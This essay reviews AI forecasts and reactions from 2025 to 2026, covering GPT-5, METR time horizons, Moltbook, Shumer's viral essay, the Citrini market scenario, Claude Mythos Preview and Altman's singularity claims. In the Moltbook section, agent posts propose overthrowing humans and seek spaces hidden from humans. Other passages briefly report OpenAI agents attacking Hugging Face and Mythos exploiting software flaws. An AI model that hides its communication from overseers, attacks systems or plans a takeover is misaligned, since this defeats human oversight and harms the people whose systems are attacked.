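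Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. He also suggested that the first truly frightening demonstration might be an AI hacking important systems on its own, and that the mood in Washington would darken in 2026 or 2027. The government AI project he predicted has not appeared, but he gave it until 2028.

Nearly all these successes come from extending trends that were visible when the forecasters wrote. That is an achievement, since many experts expected the trends to stop, but it provides little evidence about whether automated research would lead to superintelligence within months. That claim can't be tested against the scenario until March 2027, when OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. Superintelligence follows in December.

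## The launch of GPT-5 and the belief that progress had stalled

Four months after *AI 2027* forecast runaway AI self-improvement, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. Some people in the White House reached much the same conclusion before the results of 2026 proved it wrong.

### The wait and the disappointment

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the public waited more than two years for GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes the delays. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. Sam Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then delayed GPT-5 again in April.

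Altman nevertheless kept expectations high. In January he had written that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (IEEE Spectrum, 2025). *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025) reports that on the night before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. He also compared GPT-5 to the first iPhone to have a sharper screen, a more modest claim that turned out to be more accurate.

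The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 went badly. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question was faulty, usage limits were tight, and OpenAI's presentation included misleading graphs. Many users disliked the new model's personality, and OpenAI brought back the old model. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, GPT-5 scored 9.9 per cent and its rival Grok 4 scored 16 per cent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "just the latest incremental advance".

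Commentators soon turned from GPT-5 to the whole field of AI. By 11 August, an Edinburgh academic had suggested in The Conversation (2025) that the release might mark the end of ever more complicated models. CTech's *AI plateau?* reported researchers' doubts about further progress, and a columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2025) asked whether an "AI winter", a lull in real progress, had arrived. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* said that Wall Street was starting to doubt the technology companies' promises. A column carried by Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, warned that such promises could "blow up the whole US economy". According to The Week's *GPT-5*, however, investors were largely unconcerned.

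In late August, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Altman no longer found the term "AGI" useful.

### David Sacks and the "Goldilocks" post

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, published a post on X on 9 August. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote, referring to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He said they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising.

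The post refers to "the latest releases of AI models" without naming GPT-5. Sacks praised "strong improvement" in quality and price and didn't claim that progress had stopped. He also allowed that the situation could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted most of the post, including this caveat, but left out the praise. Fortune (2025) presented the post mainly as reassurance about the economy. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was less careful than Sacks and wrote that imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

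Sacks's evidence bears only on a takeoff in which one company pulls far ahead. Five companies can be level with one another while all improving very fast. The timing also weakens his argument, because a runaway loop needs AI that can do most AI research, and no company had that in August 2025. *AI 2027* forecast such AI for 2027, and even then its fictional Chinese laboratory was only months behind. The absence of a runaway leader was therefore evidence against predictions of one by that summer, but only weak evidence about 2027.

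He concluded that policy should keep several strong private companies competing, encourage more American open-source models, and avoid centralised control. His greatest fear was an alliance of corporate and state power that would use AI for censorship. He did not propose a particular law.

*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, warned that the launch might give people like Sacks a false sense of security. The worry was reasonable, but GPT-5 can't have caused the administration's light-touch approach to AI. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, and the White House had published its AI plan two weeks before the launch.

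Sacks's later statements also suggest that he supported light regulation before he settled on a reason for it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. That July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several tests, which Sacks called "concerning". According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he again argued for a hands-off approach. His reason was now that China might pull far ahead, although in 2025 he had supported light regulation because nobody was doing so.

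### What METR's chart measures

Many people in the field would have answered Sacks with METR's chart of what it calls AI models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time t:

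p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

GPT-5's horizon at 50 per cent success was 2 hours 17 minutes. A LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, also reported METR's horizon for 80 per cent success, which was 25 minutes. Those two figures give the curve a slope, k, of about 0.8, which implies that GPT-5 has a little over a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

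GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes was almost exactly on the long-term trend, in the same week that commentators were asking whether AI progress had stalled. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the horizon had been doubling every seven months. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes when METR added it to the chart in April 2025. Sixteen weeks of growth at the seven-month rate would bring that to about 133 minutes.

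GPT-5 was not ahead of the trend, however, and some people had expected it to be. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that August. He concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. That is evidence against the fastest forecasts, and better evidence than the similarity of rival models.

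Readers often take the chart to show more than it does. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than somebody who knows the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. A patch can pass every automatic test and still need more work before a project can use it.

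The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. If so, nobody can properly measure whether progress has made a "big leap" or is "hitting a wall". The time horizon can still show that newer models do things older ones couldn't, which rules out a complete halt.

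### Why one launch is weak evidence

The reaction to GPT-5 depended partly on OpenAI's choice of which model to give that name. Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 was a refinement, not a much bigger model, and that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by calling o3 GPT-5. The same research would then have looked like a triumph in April, followed by a modest update in August. People also compared GPT-5 with models a few months old, whereas they remembered GPT-4 as a leap from models that few of them had used.

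A launch also reflects what a company decided to sell, and a cheap model for hundreds of millions of users need not be its best one. Three weeks before GPT-5 launched, AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the week after the launch, an OpenAI system did the same at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

Even a careful measurement of one model is too imprecise to show much about the pace of progress. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, so the true figure could be about half the estimate or double it. Four months of progress at the old rate would multiply the horizon by only about 1.5, so the uncertainty about one model is larger than the expected gain between launches. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces this problem, because some errors affect both models,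 but doesn't remove it.

| Model | METR reported it | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Over 16 h |

A comparison of only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have given a doubling time of about 14 months and suggested a slowdown. Six months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was beyond the range that METR could measure reliably. Mythos Preview alone also would not have shown that the trend had steepened, because METR's tasks were too short to measure how far above 16 hours it was.

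### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known alternative to stories of takeoff doesn't depend on progress stalling. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April of that year. They offered the comparison as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and not something like a separate species. A normal technology can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did.

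Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in, an example from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay. Diffusion is the spread of those products into ordinary use, including the changes people make to their work to benefit from them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a bank that wants to use the model to approve loans has to test it, satisfy regulators, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. A better model shortens only some of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to trail capability by decades where errors have serious consequences. They also distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects, because scores measure progress in methods, not the usefulness of products.

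They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, and to rely on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, because such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Their position differs from Sacks's hands-off approach. A favourable review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The reviewer also expected the label to be misread, and an official who heard only the title could easily take it as a reason to do nothing.

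One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that the original essay's policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason. Because AI is not normal, it argues, America must not slow its own defences while its adversaries advance.

A stronger objection is that a self-improvement loop needs only a few AI companies to adopt AI. They have the money and skills to do so, and they don't have to satisfy an outside regulator before using their own models. METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research suggests that this kind of diffusion takes a year or two, not decades. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that speeding up a laboratory does not transform the economy. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, they argued that no threshold of capability will lead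 to sudden effects. They added a guide to the essay that September and are expanding it into a book.

### The plateau reading in 2026

By February 2026 the mood in the press had reversed. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said reactions to METR's latest results had gone "from feverish to panicked". That November, METR published an update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's level to only between ten and eleven hours by then.

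The mathematical results are even harder to reconcile with a plateau. AI went from school competition problems in July 2025 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. After a summer of announcements that year, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026) argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' approaching?") that the earlier mathematical results were less original than they looked, and that talk of "runaway models" shifted blame from companies to their products. Their point about blame holds whatever AI can do, but their argument about originality can't be extended to a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

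The White House also changed its view of the danger. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials decided Mythos was good enough at hacking to threaten national security, and they opposed Anthropic's plan to give 120 companies access to it instead of about 50.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better than the view that progress had stalled, because it didn't depend on models ceasing to improve. Its timescale of decades is too long to test by 2026, but the gap it describes between test scores and useful work remains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. But models were improving on these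 tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such charts with figures from inside the companies. Extrapolating from test scores, he calculated that the best models of September 2026 should complete 27-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The companies' data on real work implied that, at the same success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of the companies' figures came from older models, which explains part of the gap, but correcting for this still left a 33-fold difference at OpenAI and a 41-fold difference at Google. On real research, then, OpenAI's agents in late 2026 were no more reliable than GPT-5 had been on METR's tidy tasks. The two kinds of work are not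 equivalent, though, because employees may give an agent work that nobody could finish, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks.

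## Viral posts about AI in early 2026

By February 2026 press coverage had shifted from a plateau in AI progress to panic, and some of the most alarming claims reached reporters through the social network X. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as the place where AI insiders talk to one another, though they are a tiny share of its users. X also had fewer daily mobile users that January than Meta's Threads, 125 million against 141.5 million. Most people therefore hear what AI researchers and founders write on X only after somebody famous repeats it or a reporter quotes it, and a claim can lose its qualifications at either step.

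### Musk's "year of the Singularity"

Musk began the year by declaring that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year. He explained the claim on a podcast, which LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. He said that AI was growing "exponentially" because of better algorithms, chips and data, and that the singularity was a point of no return, like an event horizon. He expected it to bring extraordinary abundance.

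Exponential growth is a weak reason for announcing a singularity, because it means doubling at regular intervals, not ever-shorter ones. Musk also contradicted his announcement later in January, at least if "singularity" means AI passing human ability. He said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of 2026, and would by the end of 2027 at the latest.

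The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) reported the Davos forecast on 1 February. It changed Musk's claim that AI "might" exceed human intelligence that year to "will", and its headline put the singularity in the present although the article put it in the future. The rest of its headline was about explaining AI threats to humanity, so the forecast came across as an announcement of danger, whereas LaPresse had Musk promising abundance.

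Musk may eventually be right, but he has made such claims so often that this announcement deserves little weight. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, noted that he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it did not. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traced similar remarks by Musk back to 2017 and blamed "CEO said a thing" journalism for treating each one as news. In July, Musk made the claim again, writing "We are in the Singularity" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

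### Moltbook

At the end of January, Musk found an example to point to in Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit on which only AI agents were supposed to post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched it. Huamani (2026) explains how the site worked in an Associated Press story, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI agent work on its owner's computer, with access to files and messaging apps. The owner typically gave the agent a simple personality and told it to join, and the agent could then post, comment and vote.

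Some of the posts were about automating phones. Others proposed overthrowing humans or set out the five tenets of a religion called Crustafarianism, and one asked for private spaces where "not even the humans" could read what agents wrote.

Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to*, described how alarm spread about a new social network for AI agents. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted that the site was the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. On Friday 30 January, Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote "We're in the singularity", and Elon Musk replied "Yeah." The next day Musk replied to Karpathy, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." Fortune published Ma's article the following Monday.

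Musk's post contains no warning, although the headline describes it as one. In its only other sentence, he says that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which is more like a comment on how far civilisation could still grow. Ma pointed out that Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a merger of people and machines, and inferred from the anxiety about Moltbook that most people were thinking of a takeover by bots. That inference is probably right about the public, but it doesn't show what Musk meant.

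Karpathy's caution also got less attention than his enthusiasm. He had written that he didn't know whether a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, was coming, but that people were certainly getting a security nightmare. Within a week he was calling the site a "dumpster fire". The Cascade Institute's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook* later explained "takeoff" as, in part, the moment when AI becomes self-aware. The word normally refers to a rapid rise in AI's abilities, which doesn't require self-awareness.

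Several early accounts assumed that the agents were acting by themselves. In the newsletter *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026), the Anthropic co-founder who had testified to the House in 2025, described a conversation driven by AI agents "rather than people". The campaign group PauseAI, in *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment*, told readers that bots had written the posts and called them a warning of AI's potential risks. The claim reached readers interested in security on 3 February, when Small Wars Journal's *Moltbook and the Rise of Networked AI Agents* (2026) recommended a video titled "AI Singularity Moment Just Hit" and said that unsettling themes were emerging "without explicit human direction".

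The security company Wiz had published evidence against that assumption the day before. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database, and the site soon advertised more than 1.6 million agents, or about 94 per owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site was still counting those, the other owners averaged about 35 agents each. Nagli also found that outsiders could pose as any agent and edit any post, and he said that nobody could verify whether a post was written by an agent or a person.

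Nagli's findings show that people could have written the alarming posts, but not that they did. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes the danger of advanced AI very seriously, thought the site held a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics people had chosen, though the proportions are unknown.

Even a post that an AI wrote without help is poor evidence of a plot. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania noted that language models learn from Reddit threads and from science fiction about AI. An agent told to post on a site like Reddit will produce something like a Reddit comment with science-fiction themes. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) also stressed in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype* that an agent could take part only after a person had given it access. WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn't*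 (2026) likewise denied in its title that the AI acts independently.

Ma noted that bots had connected with one another on social media before, but Karpathy thought a network of agents on this scale was unprecedented. Wiz's figures weaken that claim, since one person could add a million members. The better reason to consider the network new is that its agents could also open their owners' files and send messages, so a bad instruction picked up on the site might have consequences elsewhere.

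None of this was an early stage of an intelligence explosion, because the agents exchanged text but did not train new models or change the ones they ran on. Huamani's story ends with a more modest conclusion from Matt Seitz of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who thought the important thing was that agents were reaching ordinary people.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer's essay had much more to do with self-improvement, although many of its readers may not have known it. Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing tool. He posted the essay on his blog on 9 February and on X the next day. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a repost of a *New York* magazine interview, reports that X showed 73 million views by that Thursday morning, but calls X's figures "not-always-reliable". Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later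 figure of more than 80 million. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so these figures don't show how many people read all 5,000 words.

The essay reached people well outside the AI world. VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral* reports that the conservative commentator Matt Walsh shared it and that Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* wrote about it. The Italian business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* also covered it. On CNBC, Shumer said his core message was that workers should start using AI.

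Most of the evidence in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) was personal. In the version that Fortune published on 11 February, Shumer said he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that was usually perfect. He inferred from this that lawyers, accountants, doctors and everyone else who works at a screen would soon have the same experience. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before COVID-19 closed offices.

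Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) has a section headed "AI is now building the next AI". It quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February, which calls the model "instrumental in creating itself". It also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. Shumer concludes that the people building AI believe an intelligence explosion has already started.

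Shumer wrote as if he had evidence for a complete self-improvement loop, but his sources supported only part of one. According to the next sentence of OpenAI's documentation, the Codex team used early versions of the model to find faults in its training, manage its release and interpret test results. People were running the process with AI's help. Amodei did write that the feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month", but he put the autonomous version in the future.

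Fortune's shortened version leaves out that section. Its readers got the warning about jobs and the advice to buy a $20 subscription, but not the argument for why Shumer expected change to come so fast. They could easily have taken the essay for a forecast about office software, whereas the full text presents the intelligence explosion as already under way.

Chilson and Frazier, two writers on technology policy, agreed in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt* (2026) that AI could do complex work at record speed, but called the tone and conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. John Coogan, who had Shumer on his talk show TBPN, objected to the essay's comparison with the pandemic in *AI Is Not Covid*. The comparison fails in an important way because a virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it, while a law firm has to choose to adopt AI. Arvind Narayanan and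 Sayash Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion therefore applies to the firm.

Shumer was right to dismiss talk of a plateau, as METR's results later that year confirmed. His generalisation from building apps has proved less accurate. In late 2026, OpenAI's own agents still failed most complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, even with expert supervisors.

### The Citrini scenario and share prices

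Shumer had also cited the stock market as evidence, noting that fear of AI had wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in a week. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small firm founded by James van Geelen, published a scenario that seemed to move the market. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the firm wrote with Alap Shah, takes the form of a memo from June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen by 38 per cent (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

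The scenario's feedback loop differs from Good's. As Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) summarises it, companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the companies lose revenue and replace more workers to cut costs. AI has to become very capable to start the loop, but it does not have to improve itself. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction".

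On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1 per cent and the Dow Jones index by 1.7 per cent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Vlastelica and Ford reported the falls in individual shares in Bloomberg's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Connection with the day's AI news |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic had said its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines |
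| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | At least 6% | Citrini's scenario names them |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | At least 4% | Citrini's scenario names them |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that the scenario had an effect. These companies' shares fell at least three percentage points further than the S&P 500, and the companies have little in common except that Citrini had described how AI might hurt them. General worry about the economy would not obviously explain why a food delivery service and a credit card company both fell further than the market.

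The evidence is much weaker for the market as a whole. President Trump's tariffs were in doubt that day, and TheStreet reported that much of the financial press blamed them for the fall. The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb was also warning of bankruptcies among software companies. Anthropic's announcement is an obvious cause of IBM's fall, the largest of the day. And investors had been selling on fear of AI for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 1.6 per cent on 12 February, ten days before Citrini published. That was a bigger fall than the one on the 23rd.

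The timing is also ambiguous. Writing that day for the broker Interactive Brokers, Sosnick (2026) was surprised in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose. Traders who had read the scenario on Sunday and believed it should have sold at once. They may have needed to see others selling first, or many traders may not have read it until Monday, when TheStreet says it was circulating on Wall Street.

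One academic study of these days, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), measured how far share returns departed from their normal pattern around 24 February. It found the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue depended most directly on work that AI could speed up. But its main window runs from the day before to the day after, so it cannot separate the effect of Citrini's scenario from IBM's fall that Monday or from other events over the next two days. The paper describes its result as exploratory. A better test of Citrini's influence would compare every company in the scenario with similar companies that it left out, because news stories tend to list the ones that fell.

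Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The evidence supports little more than that. The scenario probably hurt the shares of companies it named, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to the fall in the index.

Even proof that the story moved prices would not show that investors believed it, since some may have sold because they expected others to. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who took it for news. Citrini's readers had less excuse for that mistake, because Citrini explained in the preface what they were reading.

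The White House replied within two days of publication. Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"* reported that Pierre Yared, acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, called the scenario "science fiction". He also said it "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He argued that AI either raises production, and with it income and spending, or fails to deliver on its promise.

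This is a good reason to doubt that a highly productive economy would stay poor for long, but accounting alone doesn't settle the matter. Income and production also match in a recession, when people buy less and companies produce less. They still match if most of the income goes to the owners of AI and little to workers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered Citrini with current economic data, which is a better test of whether such a crisis has begun, but not of whether it could begin by 2028. Yared's comments were a minor form of policy attention, since an official answered a question about a viral post and the administration kept its policy.

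By April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* was describing both Shumer's essay and Citrini's scenario as modern science fiction that was probably wrong. The same article cited the $2 trillion fall in software shares as proof that "AI havoc is no longer theoretical". Using the fall to confirm the posts is partly circular, because share prices reflect investors' expectations, which viral posts were by then helping to shape.

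### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April sounded at least as dramatic as anything Shumer had written. The company said it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about forty organisations, and later to more, so that they could repair their systems first.

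Many people suspected that Anthropic's model Mythos was overhyped. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and said it "smells overhyped to me". Marcus added that whether Mythos counted as AGI was beside the point, because AI can do harm without being AGI. The policy institute IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, told governments to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, whom critics accused of exaggerating in a video about the model, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50".

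This claim was specific enough to test, unlike the claim that a singularity has begun. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially at simulated attacks with many stages. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, a limit Quinn emphasised when reporting the result for the technology site Digit.

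The fullest review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came out on 11 June. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into one index and plotted models on it by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch also explained why some critics had seen no difference between the two models. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had relied on tests on which both models scored nearly full marks.

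Epoch's answer was less clear on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search.

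Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support that suspicion. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch thought the practical gain might be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which would save human reviewers time.

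Epoch concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The finding concerns only one skill, and the model was seven months ahead of the trend, which is not enough to show that the trend had changed. But the finding was enough to matter to officials. To object to wider access, the White House only had to believe that the model was dangerously good at hacking, and did not need a view about self-improving AI.

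## Sam Altman's statement that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman made a version of Musk's January claim seven months earlier, in June 2025. His blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

The rest of the essay describes a slower process than that sentence suggests. Altman wrote about several loops that reinforce one another. Scientists use AI to do more research, including research on AI, and some had told him they were two or three times more productive. AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data centres, which run more AI. Later, once people had built the first million humanoid robots, those robots could mine, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots and chip factories. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said it was not the same as an AI rewriting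 its own code unaided. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes much as they do now.

Altman argued that the change would feel manageable because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of exponential curves. Suppose AI's ability doubles every year, so that P(t) = 2^t. Then P(t+5)/P(t) = 32 whatever the date, and people in 2020, 2025 and 2030 all see a 32-fold rise over the next five years. But a curve that looks the same from every point has no point at which a singularity could begin, because a singularity would require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

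One passage in Altman's essay doesn't fit the smooth curve and leaves open the fast takeoff that the title plays down. Altman wrote that if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month (120 times the normal speed), the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". Leopold Aschenbrenner had expected a decade of progress in a year, and thought it would force the US government to take charge of AI.

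### How the press read the essay

In the *Fortune* article *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) placed Altman in the slow-takeoff camp and quoted his qualification about self-improvement, but the headline said that new research backed him up. That research was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the computer scientist Jeff Clune. The agent takes a coding test, reads the logs of its performance, proposes and makes one change to its own code, and takes the test again. Working versions go into an archive, including ones that score worse than the versions they came from, so that the search can back out of dead ends. After 80 generations, the agent's score on one standard test had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

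That result shows that an AI can improve the software around a language model. The AI did not change the model itself, and its improvements still worked when the researchers swapped in a different model. The experiment therefore supports Altman's modest claim about a larval loop, but it is not evidence that a takeoff had started.

IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* was less careful. Its headline reported Altman as saying that AI was already rewriting its own code, although the article quoted his sentence distinguishing current AI from a system that does so by itself.

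Other readers focused on the essay's purpose. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for writing it but thought it was meant to convince people that everything would be fine, when in his view it would not be by default. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please, a newsletter that favours rapid technological progress, also described the essay's title as persuasion, since it suggested that superintelligence would be manageable and even mundane. Nearly 600,000 people had read the essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Altman's next remark on the subject was much shorter and reached many more people.

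### The podcast remark

Sam Altman told the podcaster Ti Morse, "We are now, like, in the singularity," in an interview released on 25 July 2026 (*Sam Altman*, *Relentless*). He said he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be hugely positive for the world, but that no single moment was the tipping point. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* paraphrased him as saying that people were moving into the singularity gradually.

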